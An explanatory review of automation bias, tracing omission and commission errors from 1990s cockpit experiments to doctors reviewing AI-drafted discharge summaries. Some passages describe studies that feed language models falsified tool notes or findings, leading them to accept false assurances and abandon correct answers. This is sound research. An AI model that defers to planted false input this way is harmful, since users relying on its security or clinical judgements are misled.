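# Omission and Commission Errors in the Use of Generative AI Outputs

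## How omission and commission errors were first defined and measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s sorted the resulting errors into two kinds. An omission error occurs when a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as when a pilot misses a drift in altitude because no alert sounded. A commission error occurs when a person follows the aid's wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a computer display showed it as faulty.

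Researchers in medicine and other fields adopted these terms, and some now apply them to generative AI, meaning systems that write a whole answer, summary or draft. One such output can be mostly correct but contain one wrong sentence and leave out something important. It is unclear whether the two categories can still classify the user's mistakes in that case, or whether researchers need a third for work that a user approves although it has become subtly worse. The answer depends largely on what the categories originally measured. The aids in the first experiments were far simpler than a chatbot, since they only showed or didn't show a line of text on a screen.

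### The definitions

Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, led the early work. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described automation bias as the errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Their evidence of omission and commission errors came from pilots' own reports, pilots in flight simulators and students doing other tasks. Two years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used nearly the same wording in *Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits with computer displays.

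These two texts equate the bias with the errors. The same group also defined the bias as a tendency that results in errors, in a passage quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring. This second definition is more useful because someone can rely on an aid that happens to be right, in which case the tendency is present but causes no error. An experimenter who wants to observe the tendency has to make the aid fail.

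In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that a user's response only counts as biased if evidence against the aid was available. On their account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does, even though the plane ends up in the same place in both cases.

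### The simulated-flight experiment

The most detailed early measurement of both errors comes from Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on a research agreement with NASA Ames. Eighty undergraduates "flew" eight trials on computers, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with the symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press one of two buttons whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map, and press a button when a gauge's indicator entered a red zone. If three gauges went red together, they had to press a separate reset button instead. If they didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

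Half of the participants had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. The other half did the same tasks without it. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, displayed nothing for six, and for the other six gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the aided participants in advance that the aid could fail in both ways and that all their other instruments were always accurate.

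Skitka counted an omission error only when a participant made no response at all to one of the six silent events. Pressing the wrong button did not count, because it showed that the participant had noticed something. She counted a commission error when the response matched the aid's wrong directive. The unaided group provided a proper control for omission errors, because it faced the same six events without any prompts. There was no such control for commission errors, because the unaided group received no directives to follow, so Skitka treated those figures as a descriptive baseline.

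Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while those without it missed 0.18. The unaided figure estimates how many events people would have missed anyway, which matters because a miss counts as an omission error only if it happened *because* the aid did not flag the problem. (Skitka also reports the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six gives about 59%.) The aided participants made an average of 3.92 of six possible commission errors. Only one of them made none, and 23.1% followed the aid all six times.

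They still did better overall. The table shows average correct responses. Skitka reports the first and last rows, and the two in between follow from her figures by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which it displayed nothing | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which its directive was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

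So with the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. An aid can therefore help overall even if its users often make errors when it fails. If those rates of gain and loss held at other levels of reliability, the aid would no longer be a net benefit once it failed on roughly a fifth of events. They probably wouldn't hold exactly, because people would notice a much worse aid.

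The bottom of the "without" column also makes the missing control less of a problem. People without an aid cannot make a commission error, but they can still take the same wrong action, and the unaided group here seems to have almost never done so. The wrong action is not always so rare without automation. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulation by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% shut it down, but so did 25% of those with a traditional one, so some of what looks like obedience to an aid would have happened without it.

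Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, so an exaggerated idea of it does not explain these results. The aid was right about 94% of the time, both in notifying participants of events and in its directives, but they guessed about 81% and 82%. Participants who made more errors of either kind tended to agree more that the aid made their responses more accurate and let them off-load responsibility (correlations between .44 and .66). Participants gave these answers after the flights, so the answers may partly be accounts of what they had just done.

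### Why people follow a wrong directive

It is impossible to tell from a button press whether the person had looked at the gauges. Skitka considered two explanations for why people followed a directive that the gauges contradicted. The first, which she called "short-circuited analysis", is that people act on the directive before they look at anything else. The second, discounting, is that they look at the gauges, see the contradiction and follow the aid anyway.

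Skitka tried to separate the two with three scenario studies in which participants didn't have to look for information. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down. They made this choice 18 times, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport. A choice for the computer scored +1 and a choice for the gauges −1. Both sources had the same range of stated reliabilities, so a general habit of discounting the gauges would have pushed the average above zero. The average was 0.01. A study with 69 students about a car with a possibly overheating engine gave −0.01, and one with 61 students about a nuclear reactor gave 0.04. In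 all three studies, a source's stated reliability affected how often people followed it.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to check, and that omission and commission errors both result from reduced vigilance. If she is right, the two categories describe what the aid did (stayed silent or gave a wrong directive) better than they describe the user's state of mind. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, similarly gives attention the central role in both automation bias and complacency about automation.

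However, the inference is indirect. Skitka did not track where the flight participants were looking, and the scenarios stated each source's reliability as a percentage, which people in cockpits and offices rarely have. The averages also hide differences between students. In the airplane study, the scores clustered on both sides of zero, so some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues keep both explanations as two forms of the bias. In the weak form, the user does not consult the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the user knows of it and defers to the system anyway.

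Some of the commission errors in the flight task might also have reflected a preference for action, because the aid always recommended doing something, while the instruments generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. To test this, Skitka varied the source of the advice to act in the car and reactor studies. The computer recommended action for half of the students, and the gauges indicated it for the other half. People leaned towards whichever source favoured acting. In the reactor study, the average score was .36 when the computer advised a shutdown and −.38 when the gauges indicated one, and the lean was stronger when a wrong decision to do nothing could release radioactivity. In the car study, people leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. A commission rate measured with an aid that only recommends action therefore reflects both trust in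 the aid and a preference for action.

### Compliance and reliance

Work on alarms produced a parallel pair of terms. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which means acting because it gives a warning, from reliance on it, which means taking no action because it gives none. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit system that warns of carburettor ice, which can make the engine fail.

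Neither response is a mistake in itself. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues connected them to the older categories, with undue compliance leading to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Their mapping applies to the carburettor as follows.

| | Ice | No ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Pilot complies, correctly | Pilot complies: commission error |
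| No warning | Pilot relies: omission error | Pilot relies, correctly |

In an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer found signs that the two responses are separate dimensions of trust. Students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment.

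The mapping works well for alarms but less well for advice. Skitka's aid could respond to a real event by recommending the wrong button, and the table has no cell for cases where action is needed but the aid recommends the wrong one. Alberdi and colleagues explicitly excluded tools that suggest specific actions.

### Omission errors without complacency

Alberdi and colleagues think the usual explanation for omission errors, that the operator became complacent and stopped looking, is too simple. Their main case is computer-aided detection in breast screening. The software marks places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might show cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software's designers meant the marks only to draw attention, and left the diagnosis to the reader.

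In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 readers the software's output alongside 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. They chose cases so that the software failed on 20 of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only places away from the tumour. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave the same set to 19 other readers without the software. These readers recalled significantly more of the cancers, and the gap was widest for those the software had not correctly marked.

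The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second study only after seeing the first. Of the 20 aided readers, 12 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers. But that should have helped the aided group, if anything, so it is a poor explanation for their lower score. The very high failure rate is a more serious limit. Because of it, the study is informative about what happens when the software fails, but provides little evidence of how often patients come to harm in ordinary screening.

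What makes the result awkward for the complacency story is that the instructions told readers to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the software's output. The 2009 analysis offers several routes by which careful readers could still miss more cancers with the software than without it:

- False prompts take time. A reader who feels bound to account for each one has less time and attention left for the rest of the film.
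- The reader's threshold rises. Without the software, a reader might recall a woman on a moderately suspicious feature. With it, the same reader may let the feature pass and wait to see whether a prompt appears. A screening programme can only cope with so many recalls, so it is reasonable to become stricter about unprompted features when the software adds recalls of its own, but the reader may overdo it.
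- Reliance can be rational. If the software rarely misses a cancer, the absence of a prompt really is evidence that no cancer is there. A reader who searches less in such places will miss what the software misses, even while catching more cancers overall.
- Hard cases invite reliance on whatever is available. Readers sometimes leaned on the software in difficult cases although they reported that they mistrusted it.

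Alberdi and colleagues propose three main mechanisms: less searching, a raised threshold, and giving the prompts more diagnostic weight than the designers intended. They present these as conjectures and do not estimate how much each contributes. They still make a strong case that the term "omission error" describes what happened without explaining why or necessarily implying blame.

Alberdi and colleagues also define omission errors more broadly than Mosier and Skitka. They count any failure to react to a real target while using an aid, whereas Mosier and Skitka count only failures to notice problems that the aid did not flag. In one of Alberdi and colleagues' scenarios, a reader dismisses a cluster of obviously false prompts along with the correct one among them, and so misses a cancer that the software flagged. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload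 can fall outside automation bias, so a reader swamped by false prompts might make what a scorer would record as an omission error without showing any automation bias.

### Four conditions behind a clean split

Skitka could sort the errors so neatly because of how she set up the task.

The task consisted of separate events, and the experimenter decided beforehand which six the aid would miss and which six it would get wrong. Researchers can calculate an error rate only if they can count the opportunities for error. Here there were six of each kind, so "3.92 out of six" is a meaningful result.

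On each event, the aid either gave a directive or gave none. An omission error was possible only when it gave none, and a commission error only when it gave a wrong one, so no single event allowed both. This separation is already harder to maintain in mammography, where the software can mark a harmless spot and miss a tumour on the same film. A scorer can still distinguish the two errors by scoring each location separately instead of treating the whole film as one event.

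Skitka's participants could check the aid against gauges and a map on the same screen, which they knew were always accurate. Because they could catch the aid's failures, Skitka could fairly hold them responsible for doing so. In the mammography studies, a biopsy or a later round of screening established whether cancer was present, but the readers had only the film, which was hard to interpret for some of the cancers.

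Finally, the experimenter could score each response by checking whether the participant pressed a button and whether that button matched the aid's directive, without having to judge the quality of the work.

The scheme transfers well to similar settings. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applied it to software that alerts clinicians to prescribing errors. Participants made omission errors by failing to detect prescribing errors that had no alert, and commission errors by acting on alerts that were clinically incorrect. Generated prose, however, is not already divided into events, so someone has to choose a scoring unit (a claim, a sentence, or the whole document) before counting errors.

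### Two senses of "omission"

When the aid produces text, the word "omission" becomes ambiguous. Mosier and Skitka use it for an error the user makes, but in ordinary speech it can also mean a gap in a document, such as an allergy left out of a summary of a patient's record. "Missing content" is a clearer name for such a gap, which is a fault in the output whether or not anyone reads it. The doctor makes an omission error only if they fail to notice or act on the allergy because the summary did not mention it.

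False content, meaning a wrong statement in the output, is likewise different from a commission error, which someone makes by following that statement. Writers on language models do not always make this distinction. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious-disease consultation, for example, attributes errors of commission to the models themselves.

In the flight experiment, every participant who had the aid got no prompt from it for six events, but they noticed more than half of those events on average. The number of omission errors therefore differed from the number of missing prompts. It varied from person to person, and it depended on what else was on the screen and whether anyone looked at it.

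## The view that two categories are enough

The simplest approach to scoring generated prose is to use a small scoring unit. To score a mixed answer, meaning one output that combines correct statements with false content, missing content or both, a scorer divides it into claims and lists the items it should have contained. Each false claim that the user keeps is a commission error, and each missing item that the user does not supply is an omission error. If this works, no third category is needed.

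Many researchers use the two categories for generative AI, but they rarely argue that the categories still fit. The case for this view must therefore largely be inferred from what these researchers do.

### Scoring a discharge summary claim by claim

Take an invented example. A woman goes home after a week in hospital with pneumonia, and an AI system drafts her discharge summary, the document from which her family doctor will learn what happened and what to do next. Most of the draft is right, but it has four faults:

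- It places the pneumonia in the left lung, when it was in the right.
- It gives the dose of her new blood-pressure tablet as 10 mg, when the ward prescribed 5 mg.
- It leaves out her penicillin allergy.
- It leaves out the chest X-ray she needs in six weeks.

The hospital doctor who reviews the draft corrects the error about the lung and adds the allergy, but signs with the dose still wrong and the X-ray still missing. If errors are scored by claim, the doctor made one of two possible commission errors and one of two possible omission errors, so both rates are 1/2.

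If the scorer judges the document as a whole, it counts as one failure and gets both the omission and commission labels. It would get the same score if the doctor had signed it without reading it. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, much as scoring each location on a mammogram separately does.

Now suppose the draft gives the dose as "10 mg twice a day", when the ward prescribed 5 mg once a day. The doctor again corrects the sentence about the lung and leaves the one about the tablet. If a scorer counts sentences, the doctor still kept one of the two false ones, but if the scorer counts details, the doctor kept two of the three wrong details, and the commission rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

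| Draft and scoring unit | Commission errors | Omission errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, by claim | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| First draft, whole document | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Second draft, by sentence | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Second draft, by detail | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

If she had corrected the tablet and left the lung, the rate by detail would have been 1/3. In general, if the sentence she leaves contains *k* wrong details and the one she corrects contains *m*, the rate is *k*/(*k* + *m*). The rate therefore depends partly on how the AI system divided the details among sentences, which the doctor did not control.

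Defenders of the two-category view propose fixing the scoring unit before anyone reviews a draft and reporting it alongside the rate. This works well within a single study, because if two groups of doctors review the same drafts and the same scorers apply the same unit, a difference between the groups can't come from how details are grouped into sentences. It works less well across studies, because a rate of 1/2 by sentence and a rate of 2/3 by detail may describe the same behaviour.

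The doctor's case also differs from the flight experiment in a way that no choice of unit removes. Skitka's participants had to press a button to make a commission error and made an omission error by doing nothing, but the doctor made both of her errors by leaving the draft as it was. A defender of the two categories can reply that signing is the action, since she vouched for the wrong dose by approving it. That seems fair as a matter of responsibility, but it changes what the commission rate measures. Skitka's rate partly reflected a preference for action, and the doctor's partly reflects how much trouble it is to make a correction.

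The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. A commission rate for drafts may therefore rise simply because the text is awkward to edit.

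### What separate counts make visible

False content and missing content can occur at very different rates. A single count of "errors" would hide this, which is a good reason to keep the categories apart.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a sentence-level evaluation by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes, produced under 18 experimental configurations. The rate of hallucination (content with no basis in the original data) was 1.47%, and the rate of omission was 3.45%. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management.

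The gap can be larger for advice than for notes. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical answers from six AI models, scores each answer separately for the harm of what it leaves out and the harm of what it recommends. The models' mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while mean commission harm was below 0.5 for four of them and about 0.6 for the other two. Those two, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, had commission scores of 0.60 and 0.61 but omission scores of 2.28 and 0.86. A benchmark that scored only harmful recommendations would have rated them almost equally. The scores call for some caution because they came from an AI judge, Opus, and one of the six models it scored had the same name.

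*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the potential harm in clinical recommendations, using cases in which primary-care doctors consulted specialists. The benchmark counts inaction as a source of harm and includes a "do nothing" comparator to measure what happens if the doctor takes none of the useful steps. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the AI systems tested on the NOHARM benchmark made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

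Harm scores also capture differences in severity, which plain counts miss. In the invented summary, the wrong lung and the doubled dose each count as one false claim, but the dose is much more likely to hurt the patient. A scorer can weight each fault by its likely harm and still keep two separate totals, so differences in severity alone do not justify adding a category.

All of these figures describe faults in the output, though, and the two categories were meant for errors by users. The faults only determine how many chances users have to make errors. If a set of drafts contains 20 false claims and 80 gaps, and reviewers let half of each through, they make four times as many omission errors as commission errors, even though they are equally good at spotting both. Finding out whether reviewers actually catch the two at different rates would require separate evidence.

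Medical writers often use the same terms for users' errors and software's faults. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written feedback on AI summaries of patients' records. They reported missing and confusing information more often than hallucinations, and the study presents this as evidence that "errors of omission" may be a larger threat than "errors of commission (i.e., hallucinations)". It thus applies the old names for users' errors to the software's faults. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* uses both meanings within one discussion. Its "errors of omission" are assessments that a clinician might forget and that software could prompt for, while its "omission rates" are gaps in the notes that the software writes. Two papers reporting "omission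 errors" may therefore have measured different things, although this doesn't refute the two-category view.

### How recent work carries the categories over

Recent definitions look interchangeable at first. The table paraphrases four of them, from these papers: *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies; *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026); *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on scientific writing; and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a pilot study of AI agents that use tools.

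| Source | Commission error | Omission error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romeo and Conti | Acting on a wrong suggestion without verifying it elsewhere | Not acting when the aid gave no alert |
| van Zyl | Following wrong advice despite having contrary clinical information | Not acting because the AI gave no prompt |
| Hazra and colleagues | Accepting incorrect AI-generated information | Not noticing problems that the AI missed |
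| Roy and colleagues | Giving up a correct judgement for an incorrect automated cue | Missing what the automation did not flag |

The definitions in the commission column vary, while those in the omission column are nearly the same. Suppose the doctor in the example left the 10 mg dose in place because she never opened the ward's prescription chart. She made a commission error under the first and third definitions. Under the second, she made one only if she already had information that contradicted the dose, and under the fourth, only if she had first decided on 5 mg herself. The original definition covered both failing to check and ignoring contrary evidence, but two of the later definitions each keep only one of these. None of these authors presents the wording as a change.

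Writers who hold this view mostly assume, rather than argue, that the two categories apply to generative AI. Romeo and Conti did their review because earlier ones had covered traditional computer aids and not AI-driven systems, yet they took both definitions from a 2021 work by Wickens and colleagues without asking whether they fit the newer systems. In the commentary on psychologists, van Zyl restates both categories and treats the loss of clinical insight in AI-written notes as a separate problem, under its own heading. Hazra and colleagues discuss the categories in one sentence. In *Black Box Warning*, four clinicians wrote in 2023 that they "anticipate" both errors from language models, and illustrated them with cases from infectious-disease medicine.

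Hazra and colleagues gave researchers abstracts to edit for submission to a hypothetical conference. Some abstracts were AI-generated and some human-written, and only some participants knew which they had. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited versions. When participants did not know the source, they edited the AI-generated abstracts less, and the reviewers' decisions did not depend on the source. Hazra and colleagues counted edits rather than errors. That is sensible for abstracts, where much of the work is stylistic, but an edit count can't stand in for a commission rate, because a light edit might mean either that the editor was careless or that the draft was good.

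Two 2026 studies come closer to an argument. Both treat an AI model as the user and another tool as the aid. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested language models that look for security flaws in code with the help of notes from a conventional code analyser. They justify borrowing from research on people by comparing a model that reads a tool's output to a human user. Roy and colleagues likewise say they use the existing vocabulary instead of coining a term. Their agents answered yes/no questions about medical images and then received a false finding.

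The analogy holds up fairly well in these experiments, partly because of their design. The false information was a specific claim that the experimenters knew was false and that the model could check against the code or the image. These conditions are close to those that made Skitka's errors easy to sort. The studies therefore support using the categories when an AI system uses a simple aid, but provide much less support for using them when it writes a long draft for a person.

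The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more restrained, describing both kinds of error only for older, non-AI systems in settings such as aviation. It then presents evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, without sorting it into the two kinds. This may just be for brevity, but some of that evidence would be hard to sort. In one experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted both the opinions in their text and their own opinions towards those the model suggested, and an opinion need not contain a false claim or leave something out.

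### What silence means in a draft

An omission error depends on the aid staying silent, and an alarm's silence has a fairly definite meaning. Suppose 5% of flights develop a certain fault, and an alarm detects 90% of these faults and never sounds falsely. If the alarm stays silent, the chance of a fault drops from 5% to about 0.5%.

A draft always contains text, so it is never silent the way an alarm can be. If a discharge summary doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, the patient may have none, the AI system may have had no access to the allergy record, or it may have dropped the allergy while condensing the notes. The doctor can't estimate how much the absence should reassure her unless she knows what the system would normally include. An alarm's designer specifies which events should trigger it, but often nobody has specified what a draft should mention.

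Fluency may make matters worse. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* describes the output of these tools as "fluent whether or not it is correct", and a smooth summary with a gap looks much like a complete one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists fluent explanation first among the ways advice from language models differs from that of older systems, because it makes the advice more credible. This plausibly strengthens automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

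The experiment by Liu and Gao provides some indirect evidence on how reassurance works. They took pairs of functions from real software, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and asked language models to judge each. They varied only the notes that came with the code. Some notes falsely assured the model that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely warned that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Liu and Gao's explanation is that models look for the check after a warning and find it, but tend to accept an assurance without looking.

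If people behave similarly, a gap that a reader takes as reassurance could be especially hard to catch. But this inference goes well beyond the evidence, because the subjects were language models and the false assurance was stated explicitly rather than inferred from a gap in a draft. The assurance also doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model that accepts the assurance has followed a false claim, which is a commission error, but it misses a flaw as a result, which looks like an omission error.

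Defenders of this view propose listing the required content beforehand. If the hospital requires every discharge summary to state allergies, medication changes and follow-up appointments, a scorer can count each missing item. Omissions also become easier to notice, because an empty "Allergies" heading is a visible gap, more like an alarm that has failed a self-test than one that is merely quiet.

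Measuring the rate of missing content requires such a list anyway, because a missing statement can't be found by checking the sentences in the note. Somebody has to write that list, and *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, observes that deciding what can safely be left out of a record requires judgement, unlike transcribing speech. Allergies are easy to agree on, but two competent doctors might well disagree about whether the summary must mention that the patient was anxious about going home. The omission rate would then depend on which of them wrote the list. The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* drew on 12,747 expert annotations, which indicates how much labour is involved in judging clinical advice on a large scale.

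A list can also lead reviewers to overlook whatever is not on it. Before their main experiment, Liu and Gao had one model audit 30 pairs of functions. It judged 10 pairs correctly without any notes and 11 with the analyser's facts. When they presented the same facts as a checklist of obligations, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it declared more functions safe once it had worked through the items. This was a small preliminary test on a single model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But it suggests keeping the scorer's list separate from any list the reviewer sees, because otherwise the study measures how well people follow a checklist.

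### "Continue the drug"

Some faults fit both labels. Suppose the draft summary includes the instruction "Continue the drug" but omits that the patient should do so only if a blood test next week shows that her kidneys are tolerating it. A doctor who signs the draft makes an omission error by failing to add the missing caution, and a commission error by passing on an instruction that is unsafe as written.

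A small change in wording can turn a commission error into an omission error. In *Black Box Warning*, clinicians asked a chatbot for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan said to start antiretroviral therapy, the standard treatment for HIV, as soon as possible and within two weeks of starting antifungal treatment. A trial had found higher mortality when patients started it after one to two weeks than when they waited at least five. The clinicians reasonably give early treatment as an example of a commission error, because the plan stated a wrong time. If the plan had said only "start antiretroviral therapy", that statement would have been true of the treatment as a whole, and the error would have been the missing instruction to wait. A doctor who then started the therapy at once would put the patient at the same risk,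 but a scorer who went by the text would label the error an omission.

The solution is again to use a fixed scoring unit, along with a rule for borderline cases. One workable rule is to classify each fault by the correction it needs. If someone has to change or delete words, the fault is false content, and if adding words is enough, it is missing content. Under this rule, "Continue the drug" counts as missing content. An AI summary in the chart-review study described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe", which counts as false content. Scorers could probably apply this rule consistently.

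The rule makes labels consistent, but it also makes them depend on how the AI system happened to phrase the fault. Under the rule, "Continue the drug" has a gap and "Continue the drug without further tests" is false, even though a busy reader would do the same thing after reading either. The labels are good enough for counting faults and telling an editor what to fix, but they are a poor guide to what went wrong in the reviewer's thinking. The categories originally seemed able to explain that, although Skitka's own results already suggested that both errors came from the same lack of vigilance.

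The other option is to allow both labels. *IatroBench* does something similar for whole answers by scoring each one on both scales. Allowing both labels for a single instruction avoids a forced choice, but the two error counts no longer add up to the number of faults. If a study reported ten errors of each type without reporting the overlap, it could have found anywhere from ten to twenty faults.

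### Commission as an overturned judgement

The third difficulty is establishing that a wrong answer came from the aid. One popular method, which Goddard and colleagues recommended in a 2012 review, is to count the cases in which a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. This strict test excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. The main weakness of Skitka's commission figures was that they included such people.

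Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used it in pathology. They asked 28 specialists, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The specialists first did this alone. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with predictions from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit each.

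The percentage matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. One common kind of DNA sequencing has a threshold of 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They recorded automation bias when a specialist's first estimate was correct, the AI's prediction was wrong, and the specialist's second estimate was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In 29 others, correct AI advice led a specialist to abandon a wrong estimate.

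The 7% figure is a share of all 560 aided assessments, including those where no overturning was possible because the AI was right or the specialist had already been wrong. If overturning had been possible in only 100 of the 560, for example, the rate among those would have been 38%. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any AI. People who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often those answers cross the 25% line by chance.

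The threshold also hides most of the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the final estimate, which gave a weight of 0.55 to the specialist's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. Leaving aside the model's other terms, a specialist who first estimated 10% and then saw a prediction of 20% would give a final estimate of about 14%. If the true value is 10%, the AI has made the estimate worse, but the judgement doesn't count as overturned because all these values are below the 25% threshold. Under time pressure, the share of overturned judgements stayed at 7%, but the average error in those cases grew from about 19 to 28 percentage points.

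The AI helped on average while introducing errors of its own, as the aid in the flight experiment did. The average error across all estimates fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it.

Roy and colleagues used a stricter denominator, counting only cases in which the agent had answered correctly from the image alone. They calculated the share in which it then switched to the wrong answer. The strongest of their four models had 13 such cases. It switched in 10 of them when the false finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 when it came from a software tool. The source and the manner of delivery varied together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In the tool condition, another model switched in 3 of 15 cases, or 20%, but it had called the tool in only 8 of them. The researchers scored the other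 7 as non-errors, although the model never received the false finding. Counting only the cases in which it did gives 3 of 8, or 37.5%.

An agent that never calls the tool keeps its correct answer, so it appears to resist the false claim. Failing to read a draft has the opposite effect. A doctor who never reads the second page of a discharge summary approves whatever it contains, so she appears to follow every false claim on it. Without a record of what she read, a scorer can't tell whether she skipped those claims or read and wrongly trusted them.

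More fundamentally, the doctor might never have had a first judgement to overturn. The pathologists had already committed to a number and Roy and colleagues' agents had committed to an answer, but someone who receives a finished draft often starts by reading it. If she had no view about the dose before she saw "10 mg", she can't make a commission error about it on the strict measure, however carelessly she signs. The measure would therefore give its lowest error rates to the users who rely on the AI most.

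Defenders can repair this by collecting an unaided judgement. One way is to have the same doctors write summaries for the same patients without AI, some weeks before or after. This gives an unaided judgement on every point, but the doctors must do all the work twice. It takes less work to ask them for a few key facts, such as the dose and the follow-up plan, before they see the draft, but this can change the behaviour under study. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied too heavily on AI less often if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A study that begins by asking for the dose may therefore find fewer commission errors than would occur in ordinary use.

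Another option is to compare performance with right and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Among inexperienced readers, 79.7% of ratings were correct when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison does not require radiologists to record a first judgement. But the gap in each group combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice, and separating the two would require knowing how the radiologists perform without advice.

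The remaining option is to have a separate group work without AI, as in Skitka's experiment. This preserves the normal way of using a draft, and it is the best check on omission errors because it shows how many items doctors would have missed anyway. If doctors who write from scratch forget the six-week X-ray in 20% of cases, and doctors who review a draft that omits it fail to add it in 50%, the draft accounts for about 30 percentage points of the failures. This group rate may be enough to judge whether an AI system makes summaries better or worse, but it can't establish that a particular doctor made an omission error, because it doesn't show which doctors would have remembered the X-ray without the draft.

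## The view that a third category, or a scale, is needed

Suppose the hospital doctor corrects all four faults in the discharge summary. A scorer who checks it claim by claim now finds no commission or omission errors. But the six-week X-ray appears in the last line of a long paragraph about normal blood results, where the family doctor could easily overlook it. If the hospital doctor had written the summary herself, she would have put the X-ray at the top. The summary is worse than it would have been without the AI system, but neither category covers this problem.

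One response is to add a third category for such cases. This view is largely a reconstruction, because no researcher seems to have proposed a third user error of exactly this kind. Another response is to stop sorting errors into categories and measure how much worse the work became. That approach has published defenders, at least for simple decisions.

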